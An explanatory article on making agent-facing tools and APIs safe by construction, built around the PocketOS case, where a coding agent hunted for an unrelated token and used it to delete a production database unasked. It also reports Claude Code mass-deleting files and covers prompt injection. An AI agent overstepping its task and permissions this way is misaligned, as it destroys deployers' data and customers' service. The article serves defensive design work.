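# Designing tools and APIs that stay safe when AI agents make mistakes

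## What an agent-facing tool is, and how one API call deleted a company's database

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until the task is done or someone stops it. The model acts through tools, which are any functions, commands or API endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests from other programs) that the agent can call. Some tools only look things up, but others send e-mail, move money or delete data, and a poor choice by the model when using these has effects that outlast the conversation.

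People who want fewer accidents can try to improve the model's choices through training, instructions or supervision. Or they can change the tool so that a bad choice does nothing, or does something a person can undo. Tool design takes the second approach. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing why the model chose badly, which is often hard to find out.

### How an agent calls a tool

A language model cannot run anything itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in its guide *How tool use works* that the model emits a structured request, the application around it executes the request, and the result goes back into the conversation.

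The process begins with a tool schema, a machine-readable definition that gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments it takes with their types. One of Anthropic's examples defines a tool named get_weather, which needs a location and accepts a unit that must be either celsius or fahrenheit. Anthropic's software writes these definitions into the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation, so the model reads each tool as text.

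To use the tool, the model outputs the tool's name and arguments. The host, the application that runs the agent, forwards the request to the service, normally with a credential (a key or token that proves permission). The service checks the credential, acts, and returns text, such as a temperature or an error message. The host adds that text to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

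The model and the service each lack information that the other has. The model receives the tool's schema and the result of the call, but not the code behind them. If a function named remove_item also erases the item's history and its description omits this, the model may only be able to find out by calling it. The service receives a request and a credential but not the conversation, so it cannot determine whether the user asked for a deletion or the model initiated it.

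Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines it as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. A service that supports MCP runs a server that offers tools, and the host runs a client that uses them. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), the client requests a list of tools, the model selects one, and the client sends the call. In the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), a tool definition includes a unique name, a description and a schema for the inputs. A server can also respond to a call by requesting input from the user, such as confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

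The standard has spread quickly. When it released the new specification in July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 servers in Claude's directory. A company that publishes an MCP server can therefore expect calls from agents that strangers built, running on models the company did not choose.

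Any such call involves four roles. The model developer trains the model. The agent builder combines the model, prompts, tools and permissions into a product. The tool provider builds and runs the service that the agent calls. The deployer, a person or organisation, connects the agent to their own accounts and data. One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it offers a coding agent on its own model. In the following case, a different company filled each role.

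### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, it used the cloud hosting company Railway to host its production database, the live one that customers depended on. The data was on a volume, a unit of storage that works much like a disk.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account of the deletion on X on 25 April, and reposts of it have since circulated. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quoted its main passages for ABC News and obtained statements from Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

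The agent was Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes away from customers, when it hit a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had requested. It didn't have the access to do this, so it searched for a credential and, according to Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token so that PocketOS could add and remove custom web domains.

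The deletion took one request, which the agent sent with curl, a standard command-line program for contacting web services. The request contained the token, the operation name volumeDelete, and one argument, the volume's identifier. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account of the incident, printed the same command, so its form is not in dispute. The identifier was a string of letters and digits, and the command did not name an environment, so its text did not show whether it concerned production or staging.

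Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's service required no confirmation. The backups attached to the volume appeared to have been deleted too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Farrant (2026) reported in the Euronews article *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

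Much of the press coverage focused on what Crane called the agent's confession. Crane had asked the agent why it deleted the database, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is useful, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked an accusing question after the event will produce a plausible answer rather than a log of what led to the call.

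The facts about Railway's service are better established, and they matter more for design. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page where they manage their systems, had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway had introduced this grace period the previous August, explaining in *Changelog #0252* (2025) that customers sometimes moved too fast or selected the wrong environment. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately, and the customer could not reverse it.

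*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an article Abdelwahab wrote before the incident, partly explains how the gap arose. A deletion on the dashboard starts as a staged change. Railway's server checks that the user may access the environment and, for a destructive change, that the user is an administrator and has completed two-factor authentication if the account has it. The server then marks the volume for deletion, e-mails the administrators and waits 48 hours for a cancellation. But in the published code, the wait applies only if the request asks for it and includes both a user and a record of the staged change. Otherwise, the function deletes immediately. Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint" without the delay logic. Whether or not volumeDelete used the published function, immediate deletion was the default, and the delay applied only to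 requests that met specific conditions.

In a post dated 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced that the data had been recovered. He said Cooper's team had needed only 30 minutes once Cooper knew of the problem, and Cooper gave the same figure. If both are right, most of the outage was spent waiting for the right person at Railway to find out.

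Railway then changed its API so that volume deletions wait 48 hours there too, and it also delayed deletion of the attached backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the change and said that a single curl command should not be enough to wipe a production database. Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers create tokens, and recommended Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and limits the agent to the workspaces and projects that the user selects.

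Abdelwahab wrote that the issue could not happen again. That seems fair for instant and permanent loss through this particular call, but a repeat would still take the database offline until somebody restored it, disrupting work at the rental desks. His claim that an agent on Railway's MCP server cannot go rogue because the server offers a fixed set of tools is harder to accept. A fixed set limits only the calls that pass through that server. The PocketOS agent used a command line and a token it had found on disk to send its request straight to the API, and an MCP server does not block requests sent that way.

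### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree most sharply about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered four levels of access. An account token reaches everything its owner can reach. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment. The fourth is OAuth, a standard that lets users give other companies' applications limited access. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind.

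Older documents settle part of this by showing that Crane was wrong about environments and resources. Before the incident, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that worked in only one environment. About two years earlier, in the Railway forum thread *API key with restricted scope?*, a customer called pascal had asked for a key confined to a single project and learned that project keys worked with the API.

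Crane has a better case on operations. Neither the reference nor Abdelwahab's list includes a token that a customer could create to manage domains but not delete volumes. Even if Crane had chosen more carefully and made a project token for the production environment, where the domains were, that token could also have deleted the production volume, as far as the documentation shows. A token for staging should have failed to delete it.

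Abdelwahab also conceded that the token-creation page did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path through it led to more access than the work required. This is close to Crane's complaint that the page gave no warning. The remaining dispute is whether a safeguard counts as available when the page that offers it steers people toward broader access. Railway now advises developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job, alongside a table of what each type can access.

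Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. According to the Railway documentation Crane quoted, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so he concluded that they were not backups in any useful sense. Abdelwahab says that the old API path ran a cascading delete, which also removes whatever depends on the deleted item, and that this made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard while Railway held separate disaster copies off-site. The difference matters less to a designer than it may seem, because an operation is irreversible for a user when no later call available to that user can undo it, and Crane had no such call. He was lucky that Railway's engineers could reach a copy, since the product came with no promise of one.

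People disagreed about who was to blame. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, and some readers held that PocketOS had given its agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* records Crane's reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it." But in an earlier Railway article about engineers who wipe production by mistake, Abdelwahab had blamed the tools rather than anyone's skill. That reasoning seems to apply equally when the caller that makes the mistake is a program. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic and Anysphere as developers in the case, PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and Railway's API as an implicated system. Neither "developer" nor "deployer" describes a tool provider well, although the provider was the party that could have put a 48-hour delay on the call.

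### What "safe by construction" means

The same volume could be deleted by two routes, and a mistaken deletion was an inconvenience on one but a disaster on the other. The agent, its instructions and its misunderstanding were the same on both, so the difference came entirely from the interface. An interface is called "safe by construction" if its safety property holds whatever valid call the agent makes.

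More exactly, let *C* be the set of all calls that a service will accept from a given credential, and let *P* be a statement that should stay true. The interface is safe by construction with respect to *P* if *P* remains true after every possible sequence of calls from *C*. This definition doesn't depend on the model or the prompt, so if an interface meets it, even a program that picked calls at random would leave *P* true.

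A good deal depends on which *P* the designer can secure, and there are three grades.

- **The mistake cannot be expressed.** Here *P* is a statement such as "the production volume exists". No accepted call can make it false. A credential that works only in staging achieves this for production, because the service refuses every request that points elsewhere.
- **The mistake can be undone.** Here *P* is "any volume that someone deletes can be restored for 48 hours". The harmful call goes through, and a later call reverses it. Railway's dashboard had this property in April 2026 and its API did not.
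- **The mistake is only signalled.** Here *P* is "every operation that can destroy data carries a label to that effect". The data is exactly as exposed as before. The label gives the model, the host or a person a chance to stop, and whether anybody takes the chance lies outside the interface.

The third grade is safe by construction in name only, because it guarantees information, not an outcome. It is still useful for operations that allow nothing better. Nobody can recall an e-mail once the recipient has read it, and an e-mail tool that couldn't send e-mail would be pointless. But the PocketOS case shows how little a signal may achieve. The operation had "delete" in its name, and the warning about backups was in Railway's documentation, which the agent later said it had not read.

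The definition covers every call that the credential permits, including those that no tool schema mentions. Railway had built a careful set of tools for agents, but the agent used the raw API. The definition also covers sequences of calls. A 48-hour delay earns the second grade only if the same credential cannot also end the delay early or erase the backups. Backups that are deleted along with the volume add no protection.

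Three other kinds of safeguard often go by the same name as these but work differently. Training makes a model less likely to make a bad call, which prevents a great many accidents over millions of calls, but it can't guarantee that the next call will be safe. Crane stressed that PocketOS was running the most capable and expensive model it could buy.

System prompts and project rules are text that the model reads along with everything else. PocketOS had such rules, and Crane called system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". The rule that the agent quoted back was also too narrow. It forbade destructive commands in git, the program that developers use to track versions of their code, but the deletion was a web request to a hosting company. Any sensible person would apply the rule to that request too, but a written rule names only the cases that its author thought of, and the model has to decide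 whether to extend it to others.

A more similar safeguard is host-side approval, in which the agent's own application pauses before a risky call and asks the user. Ordinary code enforces the pause, so the model cannot simply overlook it. But the host may lack the information needed to judge the risk. Cursor had access to a curl command with an unreadable identifier, and only Railway could tell that the identifier belonged to a live production volume. The check also has to work in every host that might send the request. Crane cited a Cursor employee's December 2025 admission of a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning. The service is better placed to check deletions because they must all pass through it, whichever host sends the request.

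A user also can't count on watching the agent and stepping in, because nine seconds is too short for that. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At such speeds, either a safeguard has to be in place before the call or the recovery has to work after it.

A serious argument against requiring a confirmation step that no program can complete is that it would stop automated deployment scripts as well as the agent. Abdelwahab explained that these scripts had long relied on Railway's API to do what an authenticated caller requested, without further questions. This is probably why Railway chose instead to delay deletions by two days, which lets the scripts keep running.

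### Why agents make bad calls, and what an interface can do about it

An agent can make a bad call because it picks the wrong target, misunderstands what the call will do, goes beyond what it was asked to do, or follows injected instructions. A safeguard against one of these causes may not work against another.

In a wrong-target error, an agent performs the right operation on the wrong object, such as clearing the wrong customer's cache. Interface design can help most with this kind of error. If a credential is tied to one environment, the service returns an error when the agent uses an identifier from another. Requiring a readable name instead of a string of random characters also makes the mistake easier to catch. These safeguards work only where the service has something to check the request against. If two customers both qualify for a refund and the agent refunds the wrong one, the request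 passes every check the service can make.

When a model has a wrong belief about effects, its call does more than its text indicated. The agent's explanation to Crane, which may not be reliable, describes such an error, since it said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A model learns about a tool mainly from the schema and earlier results, so the tool provider has unusual influence over these errors. The provider can describe side effects or report them in advance. Better still, it can remove the unexpected ones, so that deleting a volume leaves its backups intact.

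Overreach is a step that nobody authorised, whether or not the model understood its effects. PocketOS's agent had a task in staging, but it used a token meant for web domains to delete storage. A service can't easily detect this. Railway's API received a properly authenticated request, identical to one that a legitimate script might send, and the evidence of overreach was in a conversation that Railway never saw. The provider can keep permissions narrow, so that a domain token manages only domains, and make the results reversible. It can also ask a person before acting. Supabase, a database company, plans to use the Model Context Protocol's mid-call questions to confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data, according to its head of product in the protocol's release announcement. That helps if the host shows the question to a person and does not let the agent answer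 it.

Injected instructions are text that somebody plants in a web page, e-mail or document, such as an order to forward all invoices to a new address. An agent reads the text and the model treats it as part of its task. This did not happen at PocketOS. Unlike the other causes, injection involves someone who chooses the call in order to do harm. A warning in a tool description is a poor defence, because the planted text can include a reason to disregard it. An attacker who knows about a 48-hour window can also aim for harm that no window covers, such as copying data out. Limits in the credential hold up better, since the service applies them whatever the reason for the call.

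## Mistake-proofing, forcing functions and affordances, and what carries over to AI agents

Engineers changed equipment to allow for operators' errors long before AI agents existed. Designers of agent tools take most of their vocabulary from car manufacturing, the psychology of everyday objects and computer security. Much of that work assumes a human operator, so designers need to know which parts still apply when the operator is a language model.

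### Poka-yoke

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, called his approach to errors *poka-yoke*, Japanese for mistake-proofing. In a passage quoted in Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024), Shingo recalls that he first called it *bakayoke*, or "foolproofing", and changed the name around 1963, when Arakawa Auto Body adopted a device that kept workers from welding seat parts on backwards.

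*A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* (Grout and Downs) defines a poka-yoke device as any mechanism that prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at a glance. Shingo distinguished errors, which workers make, from defects, which end up in the product. An error becomes a defect only if nobody catches it in time. In one of his examples, a worker had to put a spring under each of two buttons and sometimes forgot one. The remedy was to put two springs in a small dish before starting. A spring left in the dish after assembly showed the worker that a button lacked one.

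The dish informs the worker but doesn't stop anything. General Motors went further with a machine that welded nuts to a metal panel, out of the operator's sight. Engineers there ran a wire through the electrode so that current flowed only when a nut was in place, and the machine stayed idle without current. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *poka yoke* entry also distinguishes shutdown devices from warning devices, such as a buzzer or a light, and calls shutdown devices the most powerful.

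A payment service can offer an agent both kinds of device. It can refuse any refund larger than the original payment, which is a shutdown device. It can also pay a refund and note in its response that the customer has now had three in a week, which is a warning. Such checks are usually cheap to add, as Shingo's devices were. Most of the 112 examples in *Zero Quality Control* cost less than $100.

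### Slips, mistakes, affordances and signifiers

*The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) divides human error into slips and mistakes, a classification Norman developed with the psychologist James Reason. In a slip, a person means to do one thing and does another, such as pouring milk into coffee and then putting the cup in the refrigerator instead of the milk. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly but the plan is wrong. For example, the Boeing 767 known as the Gimli Glider made an emergency landing after somebody calculated the weight of its fuel in pounds instead of kilograms.

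An agent makes something like a slip when it writes that it will delete the test database but then copies a different database's identifier into the call. It makes a mistake when it sends the identifier it intended to send but wrongly believes that the database is a test copy. A service that requires both the identifier and the name can catch many slips, because the two won't match, but it can't catch a mistake like this one, where the name and identifier do match.

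Norman took the term "affordance" from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. An affordance is a relationship between an object and a user that determines what the user can do with it. A chair affords lifting to a strong adult but not to a small child. Norman counts machines and robots among the possible users. A signifier is a perceivable sign of what to do, such as the flat plate on a push door.

A service's affordances for an agent are all the operations that the agent's credential permits and that the agent has some way to request. The names and descriptions in the tool schema are signifiers. A common error in tool design is to take a delete tool off the agent's list but let the agent send its own web requests with a credential that permits deletion. This removes the signifier, but the affordance is still there, as it was at PocketOS. Signifiers can also mislead. On an American train, Norman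 photographed a toilet door whose handle looked as if it should be pulled, though passengers had to turn it and slide the door sideways. A tool named archive_project that permanently erases files is misleading in the same way.

### Forcing functions

A forcing function is a constraint that blocks the next step until an earlier one has succeeded. For instance, some cash machines hold back the money until the customer removes the card. Norman describes three kinds that safety engineers use.

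An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. For example, a microwave oven cuts its power when someone opens the door. A file-editing tool can similarly block overwrites to a file until the agent has read the current version.

A lock-in keeps someone from stopping too early, as when a word processor warns about unsaved work before closing. For an agent, a lock-in could be a maintenance tool that will not end a session while a database the agent took offline is still offline.

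A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents a dangerous event. In public buildings in the United States, a gate on the stairs at the ground floor keeps people fleeing a fire from continuing into the basement. A hosting service can similarly protect a database with a setting that blocks deletion and that the agent cannot turn off with its credential.

Norman also calls undo perhaps the most powerful tool for limiting the effects of error. Shingo's devices offer little guidance on undo, since a bad weld is hard to reverse. Software can often restore what it deleted, so designers of agent tools have an option that factory engineers rarely had.

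### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) proposed eight design principles for controlling access to data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that the system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The paper credits this principle to E. Glaser in 1965.

Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, reprinted the passage for students of computer security. It argues from what happens when the designer gets the rules wrong. An error in a list of permissions tends to shut out somebody who should have access, which people notice quickly, while an error in a list of exclusions tends to let in somebody who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A hotel key card, for example, opens only the doors that the front desk has programmed into it, so a guest whose card lacks the right room goes back and complains.

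The counterpart in tool design is an API token that starts with no permissions and gains only those the customer adds, such as "manage domains". A token that allows everything except a list of dangerous operations is worse, because it will allow any dangerous operation the company introduces later until someone adds it to the list.

### Anthropic's advice to poka-yoke agent tools

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) advised developers to "poka-yoke your tools" by changing the arguments so that mistakes are harder to make. Its example came from an agent Anthropic built for SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software problems. The agent's tools accepted relative file paths, which start from the current directory, and the model made mistakes with these paths once the agent had moved out of the project's top directory. Anthropic changed the tools to require absolute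 paths, which start from the top of the file system, and reported that the model then used the tools flawlessly.

This change removed what Norman calls a mode, a state of the device that changes what the same control does. In one Airbus accident, the pilots entered –3.3 to set an angle of descent in degrees. They had accidentally selected a mode in which the autopilot treated the number as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as they intended, and the confusion contributed to a fatal crash. A relative path has the same weakness because the file it refers to depends on the agent's current directory. An absolute path avoids this problem, but it can still name the wrong file. Anthropic published no error counts from before or after the change.

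In September 2025, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommended strict data models, which enforce the form of each input, and unambiguous argument names, such as user_id instead of user. It also reported that replacing random strings of characters with readable names made Claude significantly more precise in retrieval tasks. The article also borrowed the word "affordances". An ordinary program can go through an entire address book one contact at a time, but a model that does so uses up the limited amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic therefore suggested giving agents a tool that searches contacts instead of one that lists them all.

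Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* instead suggests building on tools that Claude already understands well. It notes that in late 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified with only a text editor and bash, a general-purpose command line. Familiarity probably prevents some errors, but bash accepts relative paths and almost any command, so it has almost none of the constraints of a poka-yoke device.

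### Which assumptions about people hold for agents

Physical constraints carry over best to AI agents. A metal plate with asymmetrical screw holes fits in only one position, whoever is holding it. A service that accepts only three values for an argument rejects anything else, whoever calls it, and a model can usually correct its call once it receives the error. But this check doesn't catch a valid value that is wrong for the task. Norman recommends sensibility checks, which compare a request with what is normal. A person sending $1,000 to Korea might type the amount in won into the dollar field and request a transfer of about a million dollars. A bank that knows the customer's usual transfers can question this one, and this works equally well when an agent fills in the field.

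Warnings may work better on agents than on people. People tape over warning lights and disconnect alarms that go off too often, and they click through messages without reading them. A model processes all the text that the host passes to it, so a service can return a long, specific warning without annoying anyone. But the host may not pass everything on. Anthropic limits tool responses in Claude Code to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by default, and a warning beyond that limit would not reach the model. It makes sense to put the warning first, though the model may still go ahead despite it.

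Confirmation steps lose much of their value when an AI agent is the user. Norman explains that they catch a person's slips because the question comes as a surprise. If someone means to type a capital W but presses the keys that close the window, the confirmation message alerts them. But if they meant to close a window and have the wrong one active, they expect the message and accept it without reading. Some websites try to make people look more closely by asking them to type the name of whatever they are about to delete. This is little obstacle to an agent, which can type any name it has read. If it has mistaken customers-main for a leftover test database, it will type "customers-main" and continue. The step could help if it gave the agent a new fact, such as the number of customers who had used the database in the past hour. Otherwise, a person has to confirm the action through a channel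 that the agent can't operate.

Mistake-proofing also depends on what the operator does after a device blocks an action. Shingo wanted workers to change their methods when defects occurred, but Norman reports that people often bypass the device instead. Many trains have a dead man's switch, which stops the train if the driver lets go, and some drivers tied it down or put a weight on it. Norman advises designers to minimize the nuisance of a forcing function while keeping it safe.

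An agent blocked from finishing its task may look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it lacked access. This makes complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, especially important for agent tools. It requires the system to check every access to every object, so blocking one route is not enough when the same credential gives access through another.

Warnings that arrive after an error are less effective when an agent works quickly. On an assembly line, a worker who hears a buzzer can fix the problem before many more parts go by. An agent running a faulty script can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone can fix it, as Claude Code did when it deleted 48,000 files. Shingo's preferred method, which he called source inspection, suits this problem better. According to Grout and Downs, it means checking that the conditions are right before each operation,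 on every item rather than a sample. In a factory this can require a special device at each station, but a service can check every call with a few lines of code. It can also cap the number of deletions per minute to limit how fast an error can repeat.

### Finding the mistakes to design out

Tool providers want to find hazards before a customer loses a database. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying hazards in advance that engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. STPA focuses on harm caused by interactions between parts, including parts that each work as intended. This suits agents, because a tool that reads private files and a tool that publishes text may each be acceptable alone, but an agent that uses one after the other could publish private data.

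Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with separate tools to list events, update events and send e-mail. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting, which the user agrees to move. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails the user's colleagues, disclosing details of the medical appointment, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works as intended.

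The analysis begins with the people whom the agent affects, here the user and the others attending the meeting. The designer lists what each of them values and turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could suffer a leak, while the attendees value timely news and could hear of a change too late. The designer then works out what the system might do to cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. Doshi and colleagues arrive at two:

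- Notification e-mails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has explicitly authorised it.
- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees.

A program can't check requirements that use words like "essential" and "promptly", so the next step is to restate them as rules about data and the order of calls. Under the privacy rule, all details of an event are hidden from people who are not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An e-mail must leave out anything hidden from its recipient. This is a fail-safe default, since it protects an appointment that nobody thought to mark as sensitive. The notification rule requires one e-mail to every attendee directly after each update.

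Doshi and colleagues want software outside the model to intercept each tool call and enforce these rules. It would block some data flows outright, such as private details going into an e-mail, and require certain calls, such as the notifications after an update. It would allow safe calls without asking the user, but request confirmation when a case was unclear or the stakes were high. These checks depend on which data is private and which tools send data outside. The optional hints in the Model Context Protocol are not reliable enough for this, so the paper proposes mandatory labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output.

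Rules that are sensible separately can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention that a cautious developer could block all e-mail after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But if the agent has to list the events to find a scheduling conflict, that rule would also block the notifications that the other rule requires. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the e-mail, which avoids the problem.

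Doshi and colleagues tested the design with Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps, up to a set size, for one that breaks a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external e-mail. With the policies, it found no violations, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and e-mail the participants. This is good evidence that the rules block the leak in the model they describe, if the labels are correct and every call passes through the check. The researchers did not test a running agent or build the software that would intercept its calls. They left that to future work, along with measuring how many risky interactions the analysis finds and how tired users get of confirmation requests.

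They also limit the approach to agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. This is awkward for a tool provider, whose service receives calls from many agents with unknown tasks. But the provider knows what its customers could lose and can start the analysis there. A hosting company can decide, without knowing an agent's task, that no single credential should be able to erase both a database and its backups.

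## Separating tools that read from tools that change things

A tool provider can prevent many accidents by separating tools that look things up from tools that change them. An agent that can only list storage volumes can't delete one, however badly it misreads its task. Most services already have both kinds of operation, so separating them usually takes little work. It is harder to decide what counts as a read and to enforce the limit.

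### What counts as read-only

HTTP, the protocol behind web pages and most APIs, gives each request a method, such as GET to fetch something or DELETE to remove it. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) calls a method safe if the client neither requests nor expects any change to the server's state. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET is safe, but POST, PUT and DELETE are not.

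This definition depends on what the client asked for, so the server may still do other things. For example, most servers log every request. A GET request remains safe even if its log entry fills the disk and crashes the server, because the client didn't ask for the log and isn't accountable for it.

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, proposed a stricter separation within programs. His principle, command-query separation, divides operations into commands, which do something but return no result, and queries, which return a result but change nothing. Meyer (2003), in *Principles of Library Design*, summarized it as "Asking a question shouldn't change the answer". His counterexample is getint, a function that returns the next number from the input and moves past it. If the first call returns 2, getint() + getint() usually isn't 4, because the second call returns the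 number after it. Meyer splits getint into a command that reads the next number and a query that returns the last number read, however often the program calls it.

Even Meyer's principle allows queries to make hidden changes. *Command Query Separation* (Fowler, 2005) describes queries as not changing the system's *observable* state, so a query may store its answer to save time later.

A workable definition for agent tools is that a tool is read-only if no valid call to it changes anything the service's users can observe, apart from the service's own record of the call. The exception is needed because some fields legally require an audit record of every query (ploeh blog, *Applications and their side effects*, 2015). Looking up a patient's file still counts as a read, since the audit entry doesn't change the file. An e-mail tool that marks messages as read when the agent opens them isn't read-only,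 because the owner may rely on the unread markers to see what still needs a reply.

The other half of Meyer's principle, that commands return nothing, works badly for agents. An agent that creates a bug report needs the report's number to add a comment. If it had to look the number up separately, it might find a report that somebody else had just filed.

### What separation makes possible

HTTP distinguishes safe methods from other methods so that search engines can crawl the web and browsers can fetch pages in advance without causing harm. An agent's host can use the same distinction to let the agent make fifty lookups in a row without interrupting the user. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a host that skips the confirmation dialog when a trusted server marks a tool as read-only.

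This works only if other software can tell that a request is a read. Search services often use POST because the search conditions don't fit easily in a web address, but nothing in a POST request shows that it only searches. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) adds a method for such searches. A QUERY request carries its conditions in the body, as POST does, but the standard defines it as safe, so a program can repeat it after a lost connection without risking half-finished changes.

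Separating the tools also lets a deployer make a whole session read-only by withholding every write tool with one setting. This suits tasks such as investigating an outage or summarising last month's sales.

Separating the two kinds of tools also helps reviewers. GitHub (2026) lists 19 tools for code repositories in its MCP server, and only six of them change anything, so someone checking what an agent could damage there can concentrate on those six. A user who has to approve only writes also sees fewer prompts, and so has less reason to start accepting them unread.

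### GitHub's MCP server

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read files, write issues and merge pull requests. If the deployer starts the server with the --read-only flag, the agent gets only the tools that read.

The deployer can also list individual tools to load, but GitHub gives the read-only flag priority, so the server leaves out any write tool on the list. A deployer who copies a colleague's tool list therefore doesn't restore write access by accident.

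A hidden tool might still work if a caller knows its name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) tested this by starting the server in read-only mode and calling create_repository. The server returned an error saying the tool was unknown. In Norman's terms, the mode removes the affordance on this server as well as the signifier. The article also reports, from the source code, that the server filters tools by a flag that GitHub's developers set on each one. A write tool with the wrong flag would stay available, so the article recommends combining the mode with a token that has limited permissions.

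GitHub's tool design has had to satisfy another demand as well. Every tool definition takes up part of the text that the model can process at once. In December 2025, GitHub reported that loading three to ten of the most-used tools, instead of the default set, cut this use by roughly 60–90%. Having fewer tools is therefore attractive, and in October 2025 GitHub merged 13 operations into four tools, each with a method argument that selects the operation:

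| New tool | Operations it took over |
|---|---|
| issue_read | get an issue, its comments, its labels or its sub-issues |
| issue_write | create or update an issue |
| sub_issue_write | add, remove or reorder sub-issues |
| pull_request_review_write | create a review as a draft, create and submit one at once, submit a draft or delete a draft |

None of these mergers put a read and a write in the same tool. Read-only mode stays useful as a result, because it includes or removes whole tools. If GitHub had created a single tool for both reading and writing issues, the mode would have had to either block agents from reading issues or let them write issues.

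The merged write tools give deployers somewhat less precise control. GitHub's label_write can create, update or delete a label, so a deployer can't use the tool list to allow new labels but forbid deletions.

About 17% of users use read-only mode, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. The post doesn't break the figure down, and some of the other 83% may rely on restricted tokens or need an agent that writes. Still, the figure suggests that a safeguard people have to switch on won't protect most users. A provider could instead make new connections read-only until the deployer switches writing on.

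### Safe outputs: writing after the agent has stopped

Read-only mode suits an agent that only has to give an answer, but many agents also have to create something, such as a bug report. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents unattended, lets them do this without write permission. GitHub designed it on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse the channels it legitimately has (*Under the hood*, 2026).

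The agent runs in an isolated container and reads from GitHub through a read-only connection. To open an issue, it calls a tool named create_issue on a separate "safe outputs" server, which only records the request. After the agent exits, ordinary code discards requests for any kind of operation that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits how many of each kind can go ahead, and removes secrets and unwanted content from the text. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository.

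The requests are typed, meaning each kind of operation has its own fields and limits. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent may by default create one issue per run and close up to ten pull requests. The body of an issue must have between 20 and 65,000 characters. For Linear, a separate issue tracker, the workflow's author decides in advance which issue the agent may comment on, so the agent can't choose the wrong one. The Linear key is available only to the job that does the writing, so an agent that went looking for a more powerful credential, as the one at PocketOS did, shouldn't find it.

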